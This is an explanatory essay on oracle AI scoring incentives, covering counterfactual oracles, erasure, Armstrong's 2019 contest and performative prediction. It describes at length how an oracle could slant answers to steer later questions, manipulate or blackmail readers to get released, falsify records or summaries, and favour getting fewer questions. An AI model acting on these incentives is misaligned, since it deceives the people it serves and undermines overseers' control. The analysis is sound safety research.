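# What an oracle is scored on and whether it has reason to manipulate its inputs: a fixed distribution, the current question or the real world

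## Oracles and the ways an answer can affect later questions

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system whose only output is answers to questions. People read the answers and decide for themselves what to do. The wiki entry *Oracle AI* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of this discussion, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He examined the idea at length with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in *Thinking inside the box* (2012).

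The three started from the worry that a system far more capable than people could direct the future according to flawed goals, and that a general solution was proving harder than expected. Confining such a system to answering questions removes most of its means of acting. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes add that the limited domain may make an oracle easier to align with human aims, and they count generative models, which include today's chatbots, as a kind of oracle. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a recent version of the idea, a system that reports probabilities and whose training gives it no explicit preference about the effects of those reports.

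A confined oracle can still affect the world in one way, through its answers, because people act on them. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume that the confinement is otherwise perfect and list deception, bribery and blackmail among the things a clever enough oracle could still attempt through its text alone. They regard news aggregators that feed readers what they already believe as very weak manipulative oracles that are already in use.

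Whether an oracle has reason to use this influence depends on its score, which compares the answer with what later happens. Suppose someone asks for a company's share price in three months, the oracle answers *o*, and the price turns out to be *F*. A common score is −(*F* − *o*)². An answer of 10 when the price is 12 scores −4, and an exact answer scores 0. Statisticians call such a score proper because its expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*, so an oracle that maximises it does best by reporting its honest estimate.

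The expected score is −[Var(*F*) + (E(*F*) − *o*)²], where Var(*F*) is the variance of the price and E(*F*) is its mean. The guarantee that the honest estimate scores best holds only if the oracle's answer cannot change either quantity. Once investors read the answer and react to it, both can change, and an answer that makes the price less variable may score higher than one that does not affect the market.

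A run is one use of the oracle on one question. Researchers often write that an oracle "cares about" its score on one run or on many runs. They mean that it picks the answer with the highest expected score over that run or those runs.

### Three channels from an answer to a score

Most directly, an oracle's answer can change the outcome it predicts. Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that predicts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, so prices move as predicted either way, and accuracy alone does not determine which prediction the oracle gives. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a forecast that causes itself to be correct. A self-defeating prophecy causes itself to be incorrect, as when a warning of a traffic jam sends drivers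 down another road.

People do shift their behaviour towards what a machine predicts, even when its predictions are poor. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants chose over repeated rounds between taking one box and taking two, while an AI system predicted their choices. The system never updated its predictions, but participants' behaviour diverged according to what it kept predicting. Its accuracy rose because they adapted to it, which required no forecasting skill. They continued to adapt even after watching the system fail repeatedly.

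An answer can also change which questions come next. Machine-learning researchers study a closely related effect called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the reality it is about. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts how well pupils will do, partly from the number of books in their homes. A family that learns this buys books, so the households the model is applied to next differ from the earlier ones. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a deployed model's predictions change its environment, and the model is then retrained on data from the changed environment.

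Nothing in the book-buying case aims at the change, but an oracle that maximised its total score over many runs would have a reason to. Suppose that an answer about a chaotic start-up leads the client to ask next about a regulated water company, whose profits are easy to predict because they hardly change. That answer could raise the oracle's total score even if it were slightly wrong. Rubi and Johannes point out that the incentive depends on how the total is calculated: an oracle that maximises the sum of its accuracy scores benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises the sum of its errors benefits from receiving no more questions.

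A third channel exists when people use the oracle's answers to some questions to work out the right answer to another. For many questions, the right answer is whatever a careful person concludes, because no observable fact such as a share price will settle them. Suppose a bank asks an estate agent to predict a surveyor's valuation of a house, and the surveyor then calls the same agent to ask what similar houses have sold for. If the agent lists nearly identical prices, the valuation becomes easy to predict and the agent's guess looks good, though the house may be worth something else. The agent has influenced the evidence the surveyor relies on, without changing the house or the bank's next request.

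### Erasure and the counterfactual oracle

Armstrong's remedy for the outcome channel is to score the oracle only when nobody has read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke argue from a worst case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one possible answer would lead people to release it from confinement, and release earns the highest possible reward. Such an oracle gives the answer that gets it released. Switching it off before anyone reads the answer would remove that motive, but if nothing else were done, the oracle would also have no reason to be truthful.

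A random event called an erasure solves this. The oracle receives a question and commits to an answer. With some small probability an erasure then happens: no person sees the answer, and an automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, looks up the true value in a source that people chose beforehand, and awards the score. In every other case the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. An oracle that works this way is a counterfactual oracle. Its reward is

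*R* = *I*<sub>E</sub> · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a proper score and *I*<sub>E</sub> equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it does not. In the cases that count, nobody reads the answer, so the answer cannot move *F*, and the condition that proper scores need holds again. The best answer is E(*F* | E), the expected outcome given that the answer stays hidden. People who read it on an ordinary day learn what would have happened if they had not.

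Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that all this assumes the oracle cannot tamper with the automatic scorer. Under that assumption, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result using a causal graph. Because the reward depends on a world in which no one reads the answer, no arrow leads from the actual world to the reward, and the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

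Armstrong and O'Rourke also trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i* if nobody saw the prediction. If the public saw it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 if the published prediction was 6. The network learned only from erased runs, in which nobody saw the prediction. Its error fell to zero on those runs but stayed well above zero on the public ones, because it still predicted 6 for the company that made 7.8.

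To publish an accurate prediction, a forecaster would have had to say 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. This is a self-confirming prediction, meaning that it equals what the forecaster expects to happen once the prediction is published. The counterfactual oracle does not aim for such predictions, so its answers are less accurate about the world in which people read them. The experiment demonstrates this loss of accuracy, but it is a weaker test of safety, because a network with one hidden layer and only a company's number as input would not have manipulated anyone.

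Erasure also restricts what people may ask and how they must behave afterwards. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure, so that there is an outcome to score. People must also not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could foresee this, and would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would follow this rule, since people who want an answer tend to ask again in different words. If they did, the score would come from a world that the oracle's answers on the topic had already influenced.

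None of this requires an elaborate agent with its own goals. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, took up a question from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and concluded that a plain sequence predictor could do the same job. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes on AI safety, described the idea in terms of ordinary machine learning in a September 2019 post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In Dai's account, an erasure means that the run is randomly selected as a training example after the oracle has answered. People must determine the right answer without any influence from the oracle. Dai noted that Christiano had separately described the same idea, calling it "counterfactual oversight".

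The 2017 paper's other design is the low-bandwidth oracle. People can read every answer, but the oracle can only choose from a short list of answers they have judged harmless. At the extreme, the list is just "yes" and "no".

### The 2019 contest and the question it raised

In *Contest*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum in the summer of 2019, Armstrong (2019) promised a total of $1,000 for questions that would get useful information out of either of these oracle designs without increasing risk. In one of his sample entries, the programmers would ask the counterfactual oracle for Google's share price a month ahead. If an erasure happened, they would not put the question to any oracle for a month.

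Under the rules in *Contest*, the oracle had to receive its score by the end of each run, could get no further question before then, and was to maximise its performance on that run only. Armstrong wrote that this was "to avoid incentives to longer term manipulation". After seeing some of the entries, he added that anyone who wanted several oracles to work on one problem had to justify why that would be safe.

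The 2017 paper describes how an oracle with a stake in many runs might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous in combination. Separate oracles can produce the same effect. Suppose people trust any message of up to five bits but want to choose among 1,024 possibilities, which takes ten. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest. If they cannot check the first half until the second arrives, the two halves can form a message that neither oracle could have sent alone, and both oracles are rewarded when it works. Requiring each run to stand alone removes the motive for steering (choosing an answer for its effect on later inputs or outcomes instead of for its accuracy), at least when the effect falls on a later run. However, this requirement only stipulates how the oracle should behave and does not explain how to build one that behaves that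 way.

Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, who posts as "evhub", entered a design that might not satisfy this rule. After an erasure, a person would answer the question while consulting the oracle on subquestions, and the oracle would be scored on how close its hidden answer came to the person's. Dai asked whether the oracle might slant its subanswers to make the person's final answer easier to predict, instead of giving its best prediction for each subquestion. This is the same problem as in the surveyor's telephone call, with one system in the agent's role throughout.

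Christiano was not sure he understood the concern. He wrote that if the oracle answers each question to maximise its payoff on that question, it does not matter that people ask it other questions in the meantime. If it cares about its performance more broadly, he asked, "then don't we have a problem anyway?" Such an oracle would already have a reason to answer question 1 in a way that got it an easier question 2, even without subquestions. Hubinger agreed that this kind of coordination would be a problem "in any counterfactual oracle setup, not just this one", and wrote that anyone who wanted to build a counterfactual oracle would have to solve it. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, posted in June 2020, Armstrong awarded $50 to Hubinger's idea and $50 to Christiano's critique of it.

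Dai called the objection reasonable and kept looking for a difference between the two situations. Christiano had distinguished an oracle that cares about the current question from one that cares about something broader. A few comments later, Dai divided the broader case in two. Such an oracle might care about doing well either "in the real world", on the questions it actually gets, or on "a fixed distribution of inputs", regardless of what people go on to ask it.

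## Three objectives: a fixed input distribution, the current question, the real world

Dai's comment named three things that an oracle might maximise but did not define them. To define them exactly, let *q* be a question and *a* an answer to it. *Y* is the outcome that settles the question, such as a share price or a surveyor's valuation, and *S*(*a*, *Y*) is the answer's score, where higher is better. A policy *p* assigns one answer, *p*(*q*), to every question *q* that anyone might ask.

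The fixed-distribution objective ranks policies by

*J*<sub>fixed</sub>(*p*) = E<sub>*q*∼*D*</sub>[*S*(*p*(*q*), *Y*)],

which is the average score of the policy's answers when the questions come from a distribution *D*. One can picture *D* as a long list of questions with a weight beside each. The weights must not depend on *p*. If a policy's answers would lead clients to give up asking about start-ups, questions about start-ups keep their full weight all the same.

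Much of machine learning starts from a similar assumption. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes the goal of supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples with known answers, as minimising expected error over a fixed distribution of inputs paired with outcomes. This distribution fixes more than *D* does because it covers outcomes as well as inputs. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) illustrates the difference with a news recommender that predicts what people will click. Inflammatory stories can drive moderate readers away, which changes whose clicks the system has to predict. A false story can also change what a reader who stays will click on later. A fixed *D* gives the system no credit for changing who the readers are, but it does not exclude changes in what a given reader clicks.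 The training objective in the recent *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* similarly depends only on a fixed dataset and the assumptions with which training begins.

The current-question objective does not mention a policy at all. Given the question in hand, the oracle chooses the answer *a* that maximises

E[*S*(*a*, *Y*) | *q*, *a*].

The *a* after the bar allows for an answer that changes its own outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, express this with a function *f*, where *f*(*a*) is the distribution the forecaster expects outcomes to follow if it announces *a*. Maximising the objective then means choosing the answer that would score best against its own *f*(*a*). The objective holds every other run fixed. The oracle may be unsure what people will ask next week or how well it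 will score, but those scores don't affect the choice between today's answers.

The real-world objective ranks policies by

*J*<sub>real</sub>(*p*) = E<sub>*p*</sub>[*S*(*p*(*q*<sub>1</sub>), *Y*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *S*(*p*(*q*<sub>*N*</sub>), *Y*<sub>*N*</sub>)].

The questions people put to the oracle are *q*<sub>1</sub> to *q*<sub>*N*</sub>, where *N* is how many they ask. The subscript on the E means that the questions, their outcomes and their number all come from the world in which the oracle follows *p*. A different policy would lead to different questions, perhaps more or fewer of them, and its total would be taken over those questions instead. This objective holds constant only the way the world responds to answers.

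*J*<sub>fixed</sub> and *J*<sub>real</sub> each assign one number to a whole policy. A policy can therefore rank higher by doing slightly worse on one question, if its answer to that question raises its score on another by more than it lost. The current-question objective ranks single answers and never adds scores across questions, so it cannot reward this trade. In sequential use, where questions come one after another and no answer affects another question's outcome, *J*<sub>fixed</sub> does not reward it either.

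Ranking policies by the worlds they would create is also harder to verify. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* makes this point about performatively optimal models, which have the lowest expected error when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself bring about. Confirming that a model is optimal requires comparing it with every alternative, each on different data. Performative stability is easier to confirm, because it requires only that no other model would do better on the data the deployed model has produced. An auditor of the current-question objective has a similarly limited task, because only the other possible answers to the same question matter, although the auditor may still have to estimate what would have happened after each.

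### An honest answer and a slanted one

Suppose a client asks the oracle one question today and another tomorrow, and each answer is scored from 0 to 1. Today, an honest answer has an expected score of 0.80, while a slanted answer that exaggerates the uncertainty about a start-up's prospects has one of 0.75. Tomorrow's question will be either easy, with an expected score of 0.90, or hard, with one of 0.60. After the honest answer, the chance of an easy question is 0.5. The slanted answer puts the client off start-ups, which raises that chance to 0.9.

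Under the real-world objective, the totals are

honest: 0.80 + (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.60) = 1.55

slanted: 0.75 + (0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60) = 1.62

and the oracle slants its answer. It loses 0.05 today and gains 0.12 tomorrow, because the easy question is worth 0.30 more than the hard one and has become 0.4 more likely. Any slant that cost less than 0.12 today would have been worthwhile. The oracle needs no dislike of start-ups and no plan for the client. It needs only to foresee how the client will react, so an oracle that understands people better will find more opportunities of this kind.

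Under the current-question objective, the oracle gives the honest answer because it scores 0.80, against 0.75 for the alternative. If the hard question then arrives, the oracle answers it as well as it can and expects to score 0.60.

For the fixed-distribution objective, let *D* give equal weight to today's question, the easy one and the hard one. The honest policy and the slanted policy differ only in their answer to today's question. Their averages are

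honest: (0.80 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 3 ≈ 0.767

slanted: (0.75 + 0.90 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.75

so honesty wins again. The slanted answer would still make the easy question likelier in practice, but the easy question counts for a third of the average either way. Equal weights are not essential. If today's question has weight *w*, honesty leads by 0.05*w*, however small *w* is. If *w* is zero, the two policies tie and the objective gives the oracle no reason to prefer either.

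Neither of the objectives that favour honesty gives the oracle a reason to keep tomorrow's question the same. Honest answers also influence what people ask next, and the client may well drop start-ups after reading an honest answer. Krueger and colleagues similarly distinguish a recommender with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often consider the first better, because people also change their minds in response to good arguments.

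### Total accuracy, total error and averages

In the example the client asks two questions whatever the oracle answers. When answers can also change how many questions people ask, "doing well in the real world" has several meanings, including the two that Rubi and Johannes contrast, maximising total accuracy and minimising total error. These look like the same goal because they coincide whenever the number of questions is fixed. If the error on a question is 1 − *S*, then

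total error = *N* − total accuracy,

and for a constant *N* the policy that minimises the left side also maximises total accuracy. The goals separate when *N* depends on the policy.

Two more possible answers to today's question each have an expected score of 0.70. One would alarm the client, who would then stop using the oracle. The other would intrigue the client enough to come back with ten hard questions, each with an expected score of 0.60.

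| Answer today | Expected score today | What follows | Total accuracy | Total error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.80 | one question, 0.75 on average | 1.55 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Slanted | 0.75 | one question, 0.87 on average | 1.62 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Alarming | 0.70 | no more questions | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Intriguing | 0.70 | ten questions at 0.60 | 6.70 | 4.30 | 0.61 |

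An oracle that maximises total accuracy gives the intriguing answer, even though the questions it attracts are all hard. One that minimises total error gives the alarming answer, and one that maximises average accuracy gives the slanted answer. The honest answer is not best on any of these three measures, although it scores highest on the question the client asked.

Adding a constant *c* to the score for every question also separates the objectives. It does not affect the ranking of policies under *J*<sub>fixed</sub> or the best answer to the current question, but it changes *J*<sub>real</sub> by *c* times the expected number of questions. The constant can therefore determine whether an oracle with the real-world objective gains or loses from another question. Someone who chose a scoring rule only because it was proper could easily choose the constant arbitrarily.

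The forecasting website Metaculus describes the log score in its *Scores FAQ* as the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever happened. On a yes-or-no question, a perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less. If an event has an 80% chance and the forecaster says so, the expected log score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Making no forecast counts as 0, which is better. Metaculus also uses a Baseline score, which rescales the log score so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect one earns 100. The same honest forecast has an expected Baseline score of +28. Both scores are proper, so 80% is the best forecast under either. But an oracle that added up its log scores would do better if nobody asked the question, while one that added up its Baseline scores would do better if somebody did.

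The log score also matters outside forecasting sites because, as Oesterheld and colleagues note, it is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. If a system were to minimize the total of that loss over its whole future, it would have a reason to prefer fewer questions.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a formal version of this for an idealised agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises its total future reward. They define the agent's death as the point after which it no longer observes or does anything. If all rewards are zero or positive, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain immediate death, as long as some other action offers it a reward. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards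 from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0 is enough to reverse the behaviour. Such a shift has no effect in most theoretical work, but it matters here because the value of being dead stays at zero while the value of everything else falls. For an oracle, the end of all questions corresponds to death. Martin and colleagues warn that no real computer could run the agents they study and that practical systems may behave differently.

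Programmers have met the problem in practical systems too. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes a pair of tasks that test for it, because many implementations of imitation learning wrongly assign a value of zero to the state that ends a task. In both tasks, the agent can keep moving between two states until time runs out, or it can move to a third state and finish early. Every step earns +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards finishing early does badly on the first task and well on the second, whether or not it has learned the second task. An oracle's designers could be misled in the same way if they tested it only where few questions happened to coincide with accurate answers.

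Averages avoid the dependence on a constant, since adding *c* to every score raises every average by *c*, but they create a different preference. An extra question helps if the oracle expects to score above its average so far, and hurts if it expects to score below. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) works this out for human forecasters who want a low average Brier score. On a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, and lower is better. A forecaster who knows that an event has probability *r* expects a score of *r*(1 − *r*). Someone whose average is 0.16, which is 0.2 × 0.8, should therefore skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, an event with a 30% chance has an expected score of 0.21, which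 is worse than 0.16.

A human forecaster can leave such questions unanswered. An oracle that has to answer whatever people ask could get the same benefit by steering them away from uncertain subjects. Whether it would gain from avoiding a moderately easy question would also depend on its record, since the same question could lower a high average or raise a low one. The performative risk that Perdomo and colleagues study is a simpler average, the expected error per case on the data that arise once a model is in use. The number of cases doesn't affect it, but the mix does, so a model can lower it by attracting easy cases.

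Rubi and Johannes mention several other policies, including various weighted averages. One natural choice is to count later scores for less. If tomorrow's score counts only a fraction *g* of today's, slanting in the two-question example gains 0.12*g* and loses 0.05, so honesty scores higher when *g* is below about 0.42. Discounting therefore removes only some of the incentives to slant. A slant that lost 0.01 today for the same benefit tomorrow would still raise the total score at any *g* above about 0.08.

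Another of their examples is an oracle that is indifferent about questions and minimises the distance between its internal model of the world and the world itself. This oracle has no interest in *N*, but it can reduce the distance either by improving its model or by using its answers to make the world simpler and easier to model. They also consider an oracle that maximises accuracy on the questions it answers while "somehow" not affecting how many it would be best to answer. Nobody has said how, and Rubi and Johannes expect the oracle to steer in all of these cases. Their argument is informal, but the arithmetic supports it. As long as the score depends on questions that the answers can influence, changing the formula changes which questions the oracle would prefer but doesn't remove its reason to pursue them.

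Adding an oracle's scores together gives it an incentive to steer future questions only if the sum includes their scores. Armstrong and O'Rourke let a counterfactual oracle answer a batch of *m* questions at once and, if an erasure hides the answers, reward it with the sum of its *m* scores. This is harmless because people have already written the questions and nobody reads any of the answers before the scoring is complete.

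### Why a counterfactual oracle would still steer

Erasure removes the oracle's reason to influence the outcome of the current question. But Rubi and Johannes point out that a counterfactual oracle still has a use for its influence over people if its objective covers more than one run. It gets no reward on runs in which people read its answers. If it understands the real world, though, it can distort those answers so that readers go on to ask questions it prefers, and some of those later runs will count toward its reward.

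The two-question example shows how strong the motive is. Let each run have a probability *e* of erasure, independently of the others, and let the oracle maximise the sum of its rewards over both days. The slant costs 0.05 today, but only if today's run is one of the erased ones, so its expected cost is 0.05*e*. The benefit requires two things. People must read today's answer, which happens with probability 1 − *e*, and an erasure must happen tomorrow so that tomorrow's answer earns a score. The expected benefit is 0.12*e*(1 − *e*). Slanting therefore changes the expected total by

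*e* × [0.12(1 − *e*) − 0.05].

If erasures happen on one run in a hundred, this comes to about +0.0007. It is tiny because nearly every run earns nothing, and the honest answer's advantage today has shrunk by the same factor. An oracle that maximises its expected total picks the option with the larger total, which is slanting for every *e* between zero and about 0.58.

Operators have good reason to keep erasures rare, because they can't use an erased answer. In this example, rarer erasures make the problem slightly worse, because the bracket grows as *e* shrinks and approaches 0.07, the full advantage slanting had when every run counted. To reverse the preference, operators would have to erase more than half of the oracle's answers.

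Switching the oracle off after each run, as the 2017 design requires, also doesn't help if its objective still includes the rewards of later runs. Armstrong and O'Rourke claim safety for their designs only as long as the tasks remain episodic, meaning that the oracle's reward covers a single run.

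## When a fixed input distribution removes the reason to steer later questions

In the two-question example, the fixed-distribution objective favoured the honest answer partly because of an assumption in the numbers. The easy question was worth 0.90 and the hard one 0.60 whatever the oracle had said the day before. Today's answer could change which question the client asked next, but not how well the oracle would do on it. Dai's 2019 argument gives a reason to expect this whenever questions come one after another:

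1. The weight on each input stays the same whatever the oracle answers.
2. An input is more than a question. It also contains as much of the relevant history as people can gather, including all earlier questions and answers.
3. So steering can change which inputs the oracle receives, but not its expected score on any particular input.

Let *x* be an input of this kind and *V*(*x*, *a*) the expected score of answer *a* to it. The objective is then

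*J*<sub>fixed</sub>(*p*) = Σ<sub>*x*</sub> *D*(*x*) · *V*(*x*, *p*(*x*)).

Each term contains the policy's answer to only one input, so the oracle can maximise the sum one term at a time. On any input with a positive weight, its best answer is the one that the current-question objective would pick. A slanted answer lowers its own term and raises none of the others. This depends on *V* having only two arguments. If the expected score on one input also depended on the policy's answer to another, a slanted answer could lower one term and raise another by more.

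### Putting the history into the question

Christiano doubted that the score on a given input would stay the same, asking, "Doesn't my behavior on question #1 affect both question #2 and its answer?"

Suppose a client asks on Monday about a company's prospects and on Tuesday whether its share price will fall that week. An honest answer on Monday has an expected score of 0.80, and a gloomier one has 0.75. After the honest answer, the price has a 40% chance of falling. The gloomy answer causes heavy selling and raises that chance to 95%. If the score is 1 minus the squared error, an accurate forecast of an event with probability *r* has an expected score of 1 − *r*(1 − *r*). Tuesday's expected score is therefore 0.76 after the honest answer and about 0.95 after the gloomy one. The client asks Tuesday's question in the same words either way, but the gloomy answer changes the correct forecast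 and makes the outcome easier to predict.

Dai replied that the wording is only part of the input. Because the input also contains Monday's exchange, there are two Tuesday inputs, one with the honest answer on record and one with the gloomy answer. If *D* gives equal weight to these and to Monday's question, the averages are

honest: (0.80 + 0.76 + 0.95) / 3 ≈ 0.837

gloomy: (0.75 + 0.76 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.82

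and the honest policy wins. The gloomy answer doesn't make either Tuesday input easier. The input that follows it was easy all along, because it can arise only in a world where the oracle gave the gloomy answer.

The result reverses if the operators leave the history out. There is then one Tuesday input, and its outcome comes from whichever world the policy has produced. With equal weights on the two days, the averages are

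honest: (0.80 + 0.76) / 2 = 0.78

gloomy: (0.75 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.85

so the oracle gains from steering although no weight has moved. Fixing how often each question counts is not enough by itself. The exception is a stored dataset whose outcomes people recorded before the oracle answered anything. Missing history makes forecasts on such data less accurate, but no answer can change the recorded outcomes.

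Gathering all the relevant history sounds hopeless, but the argument needs much less. A confined oracle affects the world only through its answers, so a complete record of questions and answers is enough. To see why, let *w* be a full description of the world, including how people would react to any answer, and let *h* be a record of past questions and answers. Under policy *p*,

P<sub>*p*</sub>(*w*, *h*) = P(*w*) · *Q*(*h* | *w*) · *A*<sub>*p*</sub>(*h*),

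where *Q* is the probability that people in world *w* ask the questions in *h*, given the answers they have read so far, and *A*<sub>*p*</sub> is the probability that the policy gives those answers. The policy responds only to recorded inputs, so *A*<sub>*p*</sub> is the same for every *w* and cancels when one conditions on *h*. Two policies that could both have produced the same record therefore imply the same beliefs about the world, and the same expected scores from then on.

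The record has to cover every run, including other people's. If a second client read a gloomy answer on Monday and sold, a Tuesday input that lists only the first client's exchange leaves out the effect of that answer. But an input that contains the whole history will almost never occur twice, so a list of inputs drawn up in advance will include hardly any of those the oracle later receives. The unlisted inputs have a weight of zero or close to it, so the objective does little or nothing to determine how the oracle answers them, and its behaviour there depends on how its training generalises.

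### False histories

Dai soon noticed a gap in the reply. The first oracle might break out of its confinement and give the second a history that omits what the first one did.

Suppose the oracle gives the gloomy answer on Monday and also gets the record changed to show the honest one. Tuesday's input now looks like the harder of the two, which was worth 0.76 when the record was true. But the price has a 95% chance of falling, and an oracle whose policy is to falsify records in this way can allow for that and predict the fall. Its expected score on this input rises to 0.95, and its average over the three inputs becomes

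(0.75 + 0.95 + 0.95) / 3 ≈ 0.883,

compared with 0.837 for honesty. *V* has acquired a third argument, since the score on a Tuesday input now depends on what the policy does on Monday. The cancellation fails for the same reason, because *h* no longer lists the answers that the oracle actually gave.

If an oracle can falsify a record only by escaping, this objection adds little to existing worries about oracles that can escape. But ordinary record-keeping could also let an oracle falsify the record. To save space, operators might have the oracle write a summary in each run for the next one and discard the original text. The oracle could then leave the gloomy answer out of the summary without escaping. Dai's argument therefore requires that something other than the oracle keeps the record.

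The argument also requires that the oracle be used sequentially. Dai said from the start that it fails in nested use, where the oracle's answers to subquestions can raise its score on a given input.

### When developers refresh the dataset

Most developers eventually add recent cases to their training data, and their own system may have influenced which cases arise. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) models a lender that sets interest rates according to predicted default risk. If low-risk borrowers are more sensitive to cost, high rates drive them away first, and the lender trains its next model on a riskier population. The input distribution is fixed during each round of training but changes between rounds.

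The difference between performative stability and performative optimality, which Perdomo and colleagues introduced, matters here. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. ℓ(*z*; θ) is its loss on a case *z*, which consists of an input and an outcome, and *D*(φ) is the distribution of cases that arises when people use model φ. The expected loss of model θ on the cases that φ brings about is

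*L*(θ, φ) = E<sub>*z*∼*D*(φ)</sub>[ℓ(*z*; θ)].

A model θ is performatively stable if, for every alternative θ′,

*L*(θ, θ) ≤ *L*(θ′, θ),

and performatively optimal if, for every alternative θ′,

*L*(θ, θ) ≤ *L*(θ′, θ′).

The formulas differ in one symbol, because only optimality judges each alternative on its own cases.

The client from the two-question example shows the difference. Let today's question have half the weight and tomorrow's the other half, with the easy and hard questions as likely as each answer makes them. The average scores, where higher is better, are:

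| | On the inputs that follow an honest answer | On the inputs that follow a slanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.775 | 0.835 |
| Slanted policy | 0.75 | 0.81 |

In each column, honest answers score 0.025 higher than slanted ones, so the honest policy is stable. The slanted policy is not, because a developer who collected the inputs that slanted answers attract would find that honest answers score higher on them. The slanted policy is still optimal, because optimality compares each policy's score on the inputs it attracts, which is 0.81 for the slanted policy and 0.775 for the honest one.

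Refreshing the dataset replaces one set of question weights with another, without comparing the oracle's scores under the two. If the objective covers only the dataset now in use, the oracle has no reason to steer, even though the next dataset will be different. If the objective also counts scores on later datasets, the oracle again has a reason to steer, because its current answers can affect the questions it is scored on later. So the input distribution can change without creating an incentive to steer, provided the oracle isn't rewarded for changing it.

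A model's forecasts can shift outcomes as well as inputs. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a feature *X* is +1 or −1, and an event happens with probability ½ + μ*X* + εθ*X*. The model forecasts ½ + θ*X*, so μ measures how informative the feature is and ε measures how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. Under squared error, the stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and *X* is +1. The stable model forecasts 75%, and the event happens 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. The optimal model's forecast is less accurate as a probability, but its expected loss is lower (0.1833 against 0.1875) because exaggerating moves the event's probability further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

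Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, divide the loss of a new model θ into two parts, taking φ as the model already in use:

*L*(θ, θ) = *L*(θ, φ) + [*L*(θ, θ) − *L*(θ, φ)].

They call reducing *L*(θ, φ) "learning" and reducing the bracket "steering". In the example, replacing the stable model with the optimal one raises the learning part from 0.1875 to 0.1944, because the new model fits existing cases worse. The bracket is −0.0111, which more than offsets this increase.

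### Where repeated retraining leads

The usual response to shifting data is to retrain on the latest cases. The next model is the θ that minimises *L*(θ, θ<sub>*t*</sub>), where θ<sub>*t*</sub> is the model in use. In the example, each new θ equals 0.2 + 0.2θ<sub>*t*</sub>. Starting from zero, retraining gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on. The sequence converges to the stable value of 0.25 rather than the optimal value of 0.333, because no step accounts for how the new model will change the data.

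Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way if the loss curves smoothly and strongly enough around its minimum and a small change to the model causes only a small enough change in the data. Without such conditions, retraining can fail to converge. For example, drivers may avoid a road that a forecaster calls busy. Suppose forecasts range from 0 to 1, and a forecast of at least ½ leads to an outcome of 0, while a lower forecast leads to an outcome of 1. Retraining on the latest outcome then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no forecast is stable.

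Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed these conditions by letting the learner choose at random among models it has already used. A learner's regret is how much more loss it has incurred than the best single model in hindsight would have on the same data. They proved that if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the random mixture of past models approaches stability, however people respond to predictions. In the traffic case, a learner that retrains on all outcomes so far soon makes forecasts slightly above and below ½, and a mixture of these is nearly stable. The result also holds when the data depend on every model deployed so far, so it applies to clients who remember last month's answers.

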